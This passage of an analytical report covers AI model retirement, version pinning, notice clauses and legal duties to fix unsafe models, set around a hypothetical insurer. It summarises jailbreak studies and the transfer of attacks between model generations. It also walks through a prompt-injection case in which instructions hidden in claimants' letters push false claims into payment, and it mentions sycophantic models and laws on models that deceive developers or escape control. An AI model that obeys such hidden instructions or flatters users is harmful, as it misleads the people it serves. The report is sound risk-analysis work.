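| Exception available | The contract needs none; the documentation's safety exception fits well | None in the documentation; suspension is possible but doubtful | Security, law or system performance, none of which clearly fits |
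| Customer's remedy | Choose to leave within five business days, on 30 days' notice | Leave at any time, without compensation | The clause provides none; the insurer would have to claim a breach of contract |

OpenAI could make the change on Wednesday without breaking its contract. If the new model handles claims and questions as well as the old one, OpenAI doesn't have to send an email. If the new model refuses to answer any questions about medicines, the insurer could argue that OpenAI has reduced the service's functionality. But OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which override the main agreement if the two conflict, state that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. OpenAI could reply that the insurer never bought that functionality. That reply would be weaker if the new model also refused to explain what a doctor's letter meant.

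If OpenAI emailed on Wednesday, the insurer would have until the following Wednesday, day 9, to choose to leave. Its 30 days' notice could then run until day 39. Until then, it could use the replacement or another company's model, but the agreement gives it no right to keep using the old one.

Anthropic's position is more awkward, even though its contract requires less. It has promised not to change the weights behind a snapshot's name, so it would have to close the old snapshot and ask customers to move to another. Closing it after two days would break Anthropic's published promise of 60 days' notice, which has no exception for safety. Anthropic could call the closure a suspension, but its suspension clause probably doesn't cover dangerous advice. The insurer could fairly complain that Anthropic broke its promise, but it probably couldn't claim money.

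Microsoft has the strictest contract of the three for this case. It could argue that the danger creates a legal problem because someone injured by the advice might sue. This argument would be stronger if a regulator had objected or a court had ruled. Microsoft could also argue that one model is not a material feature of Azure, so the 12-month notice period would not apply. Its documentation allows emergency retirement, but only for "compliance or security issues", so it does not expressly cover safety either.

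On Azure, the insurer's earlier choice about automatic upgrades would probably affect it more than the legal argument. When Microsoft ordinarily retires a model, it moves standard deployments to a replacement automatically unless the customer has turned automatic upgrades off. A customer who has turned them off keeps control of its testing, but its software stops working when the old model is retired. If Microsoft handled the emergency in the same way, the insurer would have either an untested model or no model on Wednesday. Customers who reserve computing capacity in advance don't get automatic upgrades and have to move to a replacement themselves.

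These notice terms all cover the change of model, and none requires the provider to tell the insurer about the fault on Monday. Claimants could keep receiving advice that might give them a stroke until Wednesday, because the insurer could turn off the chat in a few minutes but wouldn't know it needed to. A customer negotiating over this case should ask first for prompt warning of the danger, and then for a longer wait before the replacement.

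### Whether "safety" can excuse any change

Customers' main objection to safety exceptions is that almost any new model can be called safer than the one it replaces. OpenAI and Anthropic both introduce their retirement policies by mentioning the launch of "safer and more capable" models. Anthropic also says it retires models to make room for new ones, and adds in its commitments on preserving old models that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to their number. If a slightly safer successor were enough to trigger an exception, a provider could use the exception whenever it wanted to free up computing capacity.

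The wording of the exceptions gives customers some protection. OpenAI's exception applies only where safety or compliance concerns "require" a faster timeline, and a modest improvement in the next model doesn't require shutting down the current one. If OpenAI has offered a model for two years and discovered nothing new about it, it would struggle to justify denying customers another six months. But the policy doesn't require OpenAI to publish its reason or let anyone else check it, so a customer may have too little information to dispute the decision.

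There is little evidence so far that providers stretch the definition of "safety" to shorten notice, and they have had easier ways to do it. Anthropic cut its standard notice period, and OpenAI gave developers using GPT-4o half the usual notice without mentioning safety. Other exceptions can also be broader than safety. The AWS (2022) terms let the company skip its 12 months' notice if giving it was "economically or technically burdensome". A customer who negotiates a narrow definition of safety but leaves the notice period on a web page is still exposed to the more likely ways of losing notice.

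Providers have a good reason to want some freedom to withhold notice, because attackers can learn where to look from advance notice of an unfixed flaw. If a provider announced that in 30 days it would block a way of disguising questions about pathogens as crossword clues, attackers would learn the method and how long they had to use it. The 2022 AWS terms removed the duty to give notice if the notice period itself "would pose a security or intellectual property issue". The current AWS agreement instead removes it if the discontinuation is necessary to address a specified problem, so AWS no longer has to show that giving notice would do any harm.

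This argument for secrecy works well for jailbreaks but badly for the blood thinner example. Secrecy there would mainly protect the provider's reputation, because learning that a model gives bad advice about dental work doesn't help anyone cause harm, and every customer who hears about it can protect people immediately.

A provider can usually give some notice safely, even when the change fixes a jailbreak. A notice such as "We will replace this snapshot on Wednesday for security reasons" lets the insurer prepare its fallback before the change. It also gives attackers a reason to look for the flaw, but they still have to find it. Longer notice is riskier, since a determined attacker might find in six months a flaw that would be very hard to find in two days. The risk may also continue after the repair if the old version is still running elsewhere, because attackers can compare the two versions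 to work out what changed. A provider that repairs its own API on Wednesday and a cloud platform a week later therefore has a reason to withhold the details for that week, but not indefinitely.

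## Whether version pinning can keep an unsafe model in service

A provider can correct a dangerous model by training new weights, but a customer who has pinned an old snapshot keeps using the old weights until the customer switches or the provider shuts down the snapshot. Pinning also protects the customer if the new weights turn out to be faulty.

### What a pin freezes

A pin normally freezes the weights and very little else.

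| Part of the service | Does a pin freeze it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Normally yes | Anthropic promises not to change those behind a snapshot's name |
| Safety filters | No | Anthropic retrained Fable 5's filters without renaming the model |
| Surrounding software | No | OpenAI repaired image handling in GPT-6 Sol under the same name |
| Routing and monitoring | No | OpenAI's checks on GPT-6 Astra can stop a conversation |
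| Account access | No | A provider can suspend a customer who has pinned a snapshot |
| Retirement date | No | OpenAI will close its last two GPT-4o snapshots on January 14, 2027 |

In the *Backward compatibility* part of its API reference, OpenAI recommends pinned versions and the customer's own evaluations as the best way to get consistent behaviour. Customers first have to check whether they are using a pinned version, because OpenAI introduced its GPT-6 models in its changelog under undated names such as "gpt-6-sol".

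Some researchers have seen a model's behaviour change while its dated name stayed the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment that used GPT-4o's August 2024 snapshot to evaluate AI agents that adapt to feedback. A score for the evaluator's influence averaged 1.176 across eight runs in May 2026, but was zero in all eight identical runs in June. The researchers concluded that OpenAI must have silently updated the model. That is possible, but an exact zero in every run could also mean that their software could no longer read the evaluator's answers. A change to the software around the weights could also have caused the zeros.

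A second case probably involves an alias. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared tests run with the same 14 prompts in August and October 2025. GPT-4o's behaviour through the API was about the same in both months, while GPT-5's had completely reversed. Developers could use GPT-5's chat version under the alias "gpt-5-chat-latest". In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, researchers asked for a dated snapshot of that version so that its behaviour wouldn't change after they published their results.

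An insurer can't see the model's weights, so it can't check directly whether a provider has kept its promise to leave a pinned snapshot unchanged. It can run the same few hundred old claims through the snapshot every week and investigate if the results shift.

### Whether the April 2025 update reached the API

The main safety argument for pinning is that it protects customers from faulty updates. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a good test of that argument, because developers could call GPT-4o in several ways.

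Customers who had pinned a dated snapshot almost certainly did not receive the update. OpenAI's release notes for April 25 don't mention the API, and its later account describes a change to GPT-4o "in ChatGPT". The newest general GPT-4o snapshot on OpenAI's retirement page dates from November 20, 2024, five months before the update. In March 2025, OpenAI had said it planned to bring that month's improvements to a dated model within weeks, but no such model appears on the page.

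The plain alias "gpt-4o" probably didn't change either. The forum discussion *Where can I check the model alias updates?* lists it as still pointing to the August 2024 snapshot after the rollback. A researcher named Cheng, who tested GPT-4o for sycophancy through the API, told VentureBeat that the test used a version from late 2024, before the faulty update.

The exception was probably "chatgpt-4o-latest". When OpenAI introduced this alias in August 2024, it said the name would point to the latest GPT-4o used by ChatGPT. The alias received the March 2025 update. By OpenAI's definition it should have received the April one too, but neither the release notes nor the changelog confirms this.

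A dated snapshot therefore protected customers, but so did the ordinary alias, "gpt-4o", because OpenAI had not changed it. The customers at risk were those who had chosen to use whichever model ChatGPT was running. Pinning would have helped more if OpenAI had moved "gpt-4o" to the new weights, as its aliases allow.

Customers who had pinned a snapshot probably also avoided the o4-mini version that OpenAI rolled back in June 2025. The only general o4-mini snapshot on OpenAI's retirement lists dates from April 16, before the faulty version existed.

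### Whether newer snapshots are safer

The argument against pinning is that customers miss fixes the provider trains into later weights. Kowal, Timm and colleagues documented what looks like such a fix in *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025). They told three releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March, May and June 2025, to persuade a simulated user of various statements, some of them in favour of serious crimes. Another model judged whether each reply tried to persuade the user.

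The May preview very often made the attempt, even on the most extreme topics, and the researchers reported this to Google. The June release did so about 50 percentage points less often in two categories, including physical violence. Each category had only 20 topics, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a drop. Google may have already been working on the problem, and some of the improvement may have come from filters, which a provider can also add to an old snapshot. A customer who stayed on the May version would not have received any improvement that came from changes to the weights.

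*Phare* (2025), a set of safety tests, also provides evidence for upgrading. In these tests, newer models resisted harmful requests better than their predecessors of similar size. DeepSeek's March 2025 update to its V3 model is one example.

In other experiments, newer models did worse. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) used automated attacks to try to get three Anthropic models to answer 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models rated the answer harmful. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) attacked four generations of Google's downloadable Gemma models, repeating the whole search for weaknesses three times on each.

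In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) gave the same 726 prompts to two generations of models from four companies. Twenty-six professional testers wrote the prompts, half of which included images. Human raters then scored the answers for harm, producing 82,256 ratings.

| Study | What it counted | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franco | Attacks that produced a harmful answer | Fable 5: 2.72% | Fable 5.1: 8.19% |
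| *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* | Attacks that produced a harmful answer | Gemma 2: 19.0% | Gemma 3: 33.7% |
| Same study | Same | Gemma 3: 33.7% | Gemma 4: 12.3% |
| Ford and colleagues | Prompts that produced any harmful content | GPT-4o: 4–7% | GPT-5: 26–27% |
| Same study | Same | Claude Sonnet 3.5: under 3% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 19–20% |
| Same study | Same | Pixtral 12B: 63–72% | Pixtral Large: 50–60% |

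These results don't prove that the newer weights are worse. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, and it may have been better at attacking. The tests also went through the hosted service, so they measured Anthropic's filters as well as its weights, and Anthropic had made some filters less strict for Fable 5.1. In one type of attack, Fable 5 replied to only 56.1% of attempts and Fable 5.1 to 76.4%, which accounts for part of the gap but not all of it. In another type, which used a single persuasive request, Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers to 9.5% of the requests it answered, compared with 0.7% for Fable 5.

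An insurer that pinned Fable 5 to keep its better score might still lose that score, because Anthropic can also loosen the filters on the old model.

Gemma 3 did worse than Gemma 2 in all three repetitions, but Gemma 2's results varied widely, and three repetitions are too few to show a statistically significant difference.

Ford and colleagues' figures are harder to use because they are inconsistent. Their summary gives a rise of only 8% for OpenAI's models overall and a small fall on text-only prompts, but the rates they report for GPT-4o and GPT-5 rise a lot on both kinds of prompt. They also found that the newer OpenAI and Anthropic models refused less often. A model that refuses nearly everything scores well on a test like this but would be useless for sorting claims.

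*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) reports the experiment closest to a real pinning decision. It compared versions of the same OpenAI models on ordinary tasks, such as translation, where the user had supplied harmful text. The misuse score rose by 0.207 from the GPT-4 Turbo preview to the April 2024 snapshot, and by 0.404 between two GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshots. The researchers noticed that the lower-risk versions were often less capable.

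Upgrading doesn't reliably fix sycophancy either. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) measured it in 102 models from 17 companies and found no significant trend since 2024 (an estimated fall of 0.24 percentage points a year). *LLM Spirals of Delusion* tested the ChatGPT app and found that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o but still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per reply.

A snapshot's age is a poor guide to its safety. A provider has a much better case for ending a pin if it can name a flaw in the old snapshot and show that the new one corrects it. It should also show that the new snapshot is no worse in other ways, since a customer forced to upgrade gets every change in the model along with the fix.

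The Gemma study does support one general reason to move off a pinned snapshot. Attacks that worked on one generation succeeded on another only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. A published attack on a snapshot can keep working for as long as the weights and filters stay the same, but it would probably fail on new weights. Attackers would then have to find a new attack, although the study suggests that they often could.

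### GPT-4o after the rollback

OpenAI kept some versions of GPT-4o available long after the April 2025 rollback. When it removed the model from ChatGPT that August, users protested, and it restored access for paying subscribers. Altman promised them ample notice of any future retirement, according to Nairametrics (2026). OpenAI later explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their work, especially creative work, to another model. They got about six months, but OpenAI gave only two weeks' notice of the final removal, and subscribers protested again.

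| Version of GPT-4o | Released | Retirement announced | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| In ChatGPT | May 2024 | January 29, 2026 | February 13, 2026 |
| chatgpt-4o-latest | August 15, 2024 | November 18, 2025 | February 17, 2026 |
| May 2024 snapshot | May 13, 2024 | April 22, 2026 | October 23, 2026 |
| August 2024 snapshot | August 6, 2024 | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 |
| November 2024 snapshot | November 20, 2024 | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 |

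The last two snapshots will have stayed in service for more than 20 months after the rollback. OpenAI retired the API versions as old models, not as dangerous ones. In April 2026, it said it was closing the May 2024 snapshot, along with many other models, to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose a model. It didn't rely on its safety exception for any version of GPT-4o, and a provider that considered a model dangerous would be unlikely to leave it running for months after announcing its retirement.

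In November 2025, VentureBeat reported one commentator's view that GPT-4o was dangerous and that the campaign to save it was evidence of this, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. The campaign alone doesn't show that the model was dangerous, since users also campaign to keep products that are merely good. The lawsuits over users' mental health crises are a more serious reason for concern, although they don't show which version was responsible.

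OpenAI's treatment of ChatGPT users suggests a position in between. By October 2025, ChatGPT automatically moved conversations that showed signs of acute distress to GPT-5 Instant, even if the user had selected another non-reasoning model, such as GPT-4o. OpenAI evidently thought some older models were unsuitable for these conversations but acceptable for others. The release notes describe this switching only for ChatGPT. A company that ran a counselling service on a GPT-4o snapshot through the API would have had to add its own safeguards.

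Treating the API differently from ChatGPT may be reasonable. The dated snapshots came from 2024, before the updates that Altman called too sycophantic, and many business customers use them for work unrelated to anyone's feelings. OpenAI removed the "chatgpt-4o-latest" alias first. That alias followed the ChatGPT version, but OpenAI gave no safety reason for removing it. Nothing OpenAI has published shows whether it tested the 2024 snapshots for sycophancy after the rollback and found them acceptable, or left them available without testing them.

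### Where the provider's reach ends

Like Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft's Azure sets its own end dates for the models it offers. On its retirement page for OpenAI models, Microsoft promises at least 12 months of availability, followed by six more for existing customers. If OpenAI withdrew a snapshot from its own API for safety reasons, an insurer using the same snapshot on Azure might keep it until Microsoft acted. A provider that wants to withdraw a snapshot everywhere needs an agreement with each cloud company that sets a deadline for removing it.

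Unsafe models are harder to correct on isolated networks. Some organisations, such as defence agencies, run models with no internet connection because they can't let their data leave. The provider can't retrain a filter there overnight or see whether anyone is exploiting a flaw. It has to deliver the correction to the organisation's own staff, who will test it before installing it. A licence that expires unless the provider renews it would give the provider some control, but if somebody forgot to renew it, the model could shut off in the middle of important work.

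If a model's weights are downloadable, the provider has no control over existing copies. Discussing the GPT-4o rollback, the podcaster Paul Roetzer told Marketing AI Institute that "you can't roll these things back" if a model is open source. In the Gemma study, Gemma 3 had the worst record of the last three generations, yet anyone who has a copy can keep using it, whatever Google releases next.

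The developer can still help. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two safety-checking models built on its downloadable gpt-oss models. An insurer running gpt-oss-120b on its own servers could use one of them as a filter, but someone who downloaded the weights to misuse them won't do so.

### Rules for ending or extending a pin

Providers can limit the danger of old snapshots in several ways, and most of them work better together.

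A maximum life ends every pin after a set period. Microsoft, for example, allows 12 months plus a further six, and usefully stops new customers from starting to use a snapshot in those last six months. OpenAI sets no maximum, but its snapshots don't last indefinitely. GPT-5's August 2025 snapshot will close after 16 months and GPT-4o's August 2024 snapshot after 29. OpenAI's API returns model information with an optional shutdown date, so customers can look up the date automatically.

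The best reason to set a maximum life for pinned snapshots is that it limits how many the provider has to maintain. Whenever a provider discovers a new kind of flaw, it should test every snapshot still in service, and each one may need a different repair. But a maximum life does little about a serious flaw discovered in a snapshot's second month, when the expiry date is still 16 months away.

Version pinning can keep an unsafe model in service unless the provider has a safety override, which lets it close a pinned snapshot early or move customers to another one. OpenAI's exception to its notice periods is one example. To keep a provider from using the override just to retire old models, the rule could require it to identify a specific flaw, give evidence that the snapshot has it, and provide test results showing that the replacement doesn't. If publishing the evidence would help attackers,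 the provider could show it to an outside tester instead.

Adding filters to an old snapshot usually disrupts customers less, because they keep the weights they tested. The provider could apply a stricter filter to the old snapshot than to a newer one that no longer needs it. Customers would see more false alarms as the snapshot aged. One subscriber quoted by Nairametrics complained that GPT-4o flagged even conversations about Airbnb, while o3 and GPT-4.1 never did, and concluded that OpenAI had restricted GPT-4o. One complaint doesn't prove this, but other customers might well conclude the same if a provider tightened an old model's filters without telling them.

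OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated computing capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. This suits customers who can't move in time, and it makes sense for a model that is merely old, since the customer pays for the inconvenience. But the policy doesn't exclude models that OpenAI has retired early for safety. It should, unless the customer can show that its own use is safe. For example, an insurer that uses a model only to sort claims might reasonably keep a snapshot that gives bad medical advice in conversation. The insurer should have to accept current filters, a fixed end date and a ban on using the snapshot for anything else, and paying for an extension shouldn't exempt it from a later safety override.

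### A flaw to contain in 7 days and a model to test for 90

Suppose the insurer has pinned a snapshot and needs 90 days to revalidate any replacement by repeating its tests and getting its risk committee's approval. The provider discovers that the snapshot follows instructions hidden in claimants' letters, so a dishonest claimant can get a false claim into the pay queue. The provider decides it must contain the flaw within seven days.

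These periods conflict only if the provider has to replace the model to contain the flaw. If the provider can contain it with a filter first, the insurer can keep the old weights while testing the new ones.

| Day | Provider | Insurer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Confirms the flaw and warns customers who use the snapshot | Has staff check large claims before paying them |
| 3 | Adds a filter for hidden instructions and reports how many it catches | Runs old claims through the filter to look for false alarms |
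| 7 | Decides whether the filter is good enough and releases a corrected snapshot | Keeps the old snapshot or switches to its fallback, and starts revalidation |
| 37 and 67 | Tests the filter against new ways around it | Reports any hidden instructions that its staff have found |
| 97 | Closes the old snapshot to the insurer | Moves to the corrected snapshot |

Suppose 20 of the insurer's 10,000 monthly claims contain hidden instructions. If nobody did anything for 97 days, about 65 of these claims would reach the model. If the filter started on day 7 and caught 95% of them, about five would reach the model in the first week and three in the following 90 days. Staff checks might catch some of those eight.

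Forcing the insurer to switch on day 7 would avoid the last three if the corrected snapshot had no similar weakness. But if the new snapshot referred 6% of claims to fraud investigators instead of 4%, it would also put 600 more people under suspicion before the insurer finished checking whether the increase was justified. The filter is clearly the better choice here, though it would be a worse one if each missed instruction could release thousands of medical records instead of paying one false claim.

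The plan fails if no filter can detect the flaw. If the snapshot instead treated claimants unfairly because of their names, each answer might look normal on its own, and the bias would appear only in the totals. The provider should then close the snapshot for claims sorting on day 7, even if this is inconvenient for the insurer. The insurer would need a fallback it had already validated, or enough staff to sort about 330 claims a day by hand for three months.

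The insurer may also find on day 97 that the corrected snapshot has failed its tests. The provider could then allow another 30 days if the filter still catches nearly all hidden instructions and the insurer has a date for moving to a different model. It should not keep renewing the extension, because each renewal would give attackers more time to work on the same weights.

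## Legal duties to correct a model and legal limits on the provider's discretion

Some laws require a provider to correct or withdraw a dangerous model whatever its contracts promise, and others restrict how it may use a contractual right to change or suspend one. A provider that keeps a flawed snapshot running to suit one customer may become liable to the people the snapshot harms. If it changes the model instead, it may be liable to a business customer, but that customer usually has a weaker claim because the contract can limit it.

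### What European regulators can require

The EU AI Act's strictest duty to correct applies to high-risk systems, which include those used in sensitive areas such as hiring and those built into regulated products such as medical devices. Under the current text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 20*, a company that supplies such a system and has reason to think it breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell the businesses that use it. If the system also endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the company must investigate the causes at once and inform the authorities.

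This duty doesn't apply yet. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists start dates of December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses and August 2, 2028 for regulated products.

The insurer's claims sorting is probably not high-risk, because the Act's list covers insurers only when they assess risks or set prices for life and health insurance. If the insurer also built a system on a hosted model to price health policies, the Act would make the insurer responsible for correcting that system, since the model's developer supplied only a component. The insurer couldn't retrain the model, so it could only add its own checks, switch to another model or shut the system down.

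The Act therefore requires a written agreement between the two companies, covering the information, technical access and help that the insurer needs to comply. The July amendments introduced fines for breaching this requirement. An insurer could use the agreement to get prompt warning of dangerous faults, which the providers' standard terms don't promise.

The amendments also give businesses a reason not to change old systems. A high-risk system already in use when the new rules begin to apply is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. If the provider replaced the model behind the insurer's pricing system in 2028 to fix a safety problem, a regulator might consider this a significant change, and the insurer would then have to bring the whole system into compliance.

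Enforcement for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, began on August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can also request safeguards against a systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm across the EU, but only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to appoint independent experts for that evaluation and demand access to the model, including its source code.

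Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores a request from the Commission risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. The provider can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before any fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can review the Commission's decisions, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*.

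The procedure seems better suited to a dangerous model that a provider refuses to fix than to a sudden emergency. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue", in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. Article 93 sets no deadline for these steps. Models launched before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to meet the Act's rules for general-purpose models, and OpenAI will have removed GPT-4o from its API by then.

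The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, has additional powers over most products, such as ChatGPT, that a provider builds on its own model. It can order corrective action, including withdrawal, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until the provider complies. National authorities would normally supervise a product that the insurer builds on OpenAI's model.

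One new rule comes close to imposing a continuing duty to patch. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that can readily produce child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual deepfakes of real people, unless the systems have adequate safeguards. The safeguards must be able "to correct observed or reported misuse". A provider whose image filter worked well at launch could therefore break the law later by ignoring reports of a way around it.

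Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, have made more specific commitments. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories promise to keep their most capable models on the market only while they judge the systemic risks acceptable. If the risks become unacceptable, they must add safeguards or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as necessary. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, within two days for a severe disruption of critical infrastructure and within ten for a death. The code is voluntary, but the Commission must take commitments made under it into account when setting a fine.

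The code mainly covers weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and large-scale manipulation. A jailbreak that produces instructions for growing pathogens clearly falls under it, but a model that tells people to stop taking their blood thinners probably doesn't. Product liability is the main legal pressure to correct a fault like that, which injures people one at a time.

### Liability for updates and for missing updates

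The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, even if they weren't careless. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software as a product, including software that runs on the manufacturer's own computers. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Businesses can't claim, so the insurer couldn't use the directive to recover lost profits. But it could be sued along with the model's developer if its chat service injured somebody.

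Under the 1985 directive, a manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the product was probably sound when it was released. The new directive removes this defence if the product is still under the manufacturer's control and the defect comes from an update or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer counts as having control if it can supply updates, directly or through another company. OpenAI and Anthropic clearly can do this on their own APIs, and probably can for copies on cloud platforms.

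Suppose a provider releases a snapshot in January 2027 and learns in June that it gives the bad advice about blood thinners. In July, one of the insurer's claimants follows the advice and has a stroke. The provider can't defend itself by saying the problem was unknown in January. If it had replaced the snapshot in June and the new one told the claimant to take a double dose, it could be liable for the resulting injury instead. But a provider that switches customers to a safe model owes nothing under the directive, even if the insurer has to repeat all its tests.

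In most countries, the provider would still have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product. This defence is narrow. Anthropic had a test for sycophancy in 2022, so a company that releases a dangerously sycophantic model in 2027 could hardly argue that the defect was impossible to find.

The directive doesn't require companies to issue updates, and a product isn't defective merely because a better version exists. Providers therefore can't cite it to justify retiring every snapshot that has a slightly safer successor, but they can when an old snapshot has a specific fault that makes it less safe than people are entitled to expect.

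These rules give a provider a strong reason to insist on a safety override for pinned snapshots. A provider that promised the insurer never to change or close a snapshot could be liable for a fault it had no contractual right to correct. The directive also prevents the provider from using a contract to limit what it owes an injured person. The insurer could agree to reimburse the provider, but the claimant could still sue the provider, which would bear the loss if the insurer couldn't pay.

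A manufacturer that offers a safety update is not normally liable for its absence if the product's owner fails to install it. This helps developers of downloadable weights, who can't make anyone install a correction. It would help providers of hosted snapshots much less, because they can close a snapshot without the customer's cooperation. A provider could reduce its liability by giving up control altogether, but it would then be unable to stop the harm.

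The directive's start date, however, might make a provider worried about liability hesitate to replace an old snapshot that has a minor fault. Snapshots placed on the market by December 9, 2026 normally stay under the 1985 directive, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether that directive covers software. A replacement released later falls under the new rules, and an old product may too if the manufacturer substantially modifies it. Avoiding the new rules would be a poor reason to leave a serious fault in place, since courts can also award damages for ordinary negligence.

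### Incident laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Such incidents include a death caused by a model that has escaped its developer's control, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

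New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's.

Neither law lets officials order a withdrawal. SB 53 does allow indirect pressure, because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a developer promised in its framework to withdraw a model in certain circumstances but left it running, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is a small sum for such a company. Developers can also avoid this risk by keeping their commitments vague, as most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues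 scored did.

California would probably not require the provider to report the blood thinner fault. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model could harm hundreds of people through separate conversations without clearly meeting that definition.

### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

Much of the legal pressure on American providers over ordinary dangers like these comes from lawsuits. Plaintiffs suing over GPT-4o make several accusations, some of which concern a change that OpenAI made rather than one it failed to make.

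The plaintiffs in *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, filed in November 2025, allege that ChatGPT caused the mental illness and suicide of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin after OpenAI upgraded it to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). Crowell & Moring's *California Cases to Watch in 2026* describes a related accusation that OpenAI knowingly released a dangerously sycophantic version. Paul Hebert's complaint of May 2026 comes closer to accusing OpenAI of leaving a known hazard in service. He alleges that OpenAI did not respond to four suicide notifications sent in 2025, Tech Observer reported.

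In February 2026, Judge Stephen M. Murphy granted a petition to coordinate 12 of the California cases and paused them until the court system assigned a trial judge (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, says in *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP* that the court found common questions of law and fact. That finding justifies handling the cases together but doesn't mean the claims are likely to succeed.

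On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Florida had done in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of deception, alleging that it described its products as safe when they were harmful. The states also rely on whistleblowers to argue that the company should have known about the dangers and failed to mitigate them effectively. Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed another four private suits that day and expected them to join the coordinated cases. These suits were newly filed and had no verdicts yet, and the states' complaints cover much more than GPT-4o.

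Later that month, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. The allegation has not been proved, but it closely resembles the hypothetical case about blood thinners.

What OpenAI knew, and when, will probably be crucial. In a Florida suit over a mass shooting, the company has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is harder to make about sycophancy after April 2025, when Altman publicly acknowledged the problem and OpenAI then restored a version that was still sycophantic.

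This accusation fits an existing claim in California law. Under the state's standard jury instructions, a manufacturer can be negligent if it learns after a sale that a product is dangerous and fails to recall or repair it when a reasonable manufacturer would have. Plaintiffs would have to prove that the restored version was dangerous and caused the injury. OpenAI could answer that it acted within days and had no clearly better model to offer. It may also dispute whether a chatbot counts as a product.

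A provider might hesitate to fix a fault because plaintiffs could use the fix as evidence that the old version was defective. California law partly addresses this concern by barring evidence of later repairs as proof of negligence. But the state's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the bar doesn't apply to strict liability claims, where plaintiffs must prove a defect but not carelessness. Fixing a model may therefore help some plaintiffs who were injured before the fix, but leaving the fault in place would expose the provider to claims from people injured later.

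Courts can also prevent a provider from restoring access. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reported that in April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account suspended until a hearing on May 6, after his former girlfriend alleged that he had used ChatGPT to harass her. A right to prompt restoration would do little to help a suspended customer subject to such an order.

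### How contract law protects customers

A business that objects to a change usually has to rely on its contract. Anthropic and OpenAI choose Irish law for business customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and California law for everyone else. The table adds English and German rules for comparison.

| Rule | Who can rely on it | Effect on a change or suspension |
|---|---|---|
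| California's implied duty of good faith | Businesses and consumers | The provider must use its discretion honestly and reasonably, within the contract's express terms |
| California's rule on unconscionable terms | Businesses and consumers, though businesses seldom succeed | A court can refuse to enforce an oppressive term |
| California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act | Consumers only | The provider may not mislead customers about the service |
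| Ireland's Consumer Rights Act 2022 | Consumers only | Unfair terms don't bind the customer, and the provider must meet conditions before changing the service |
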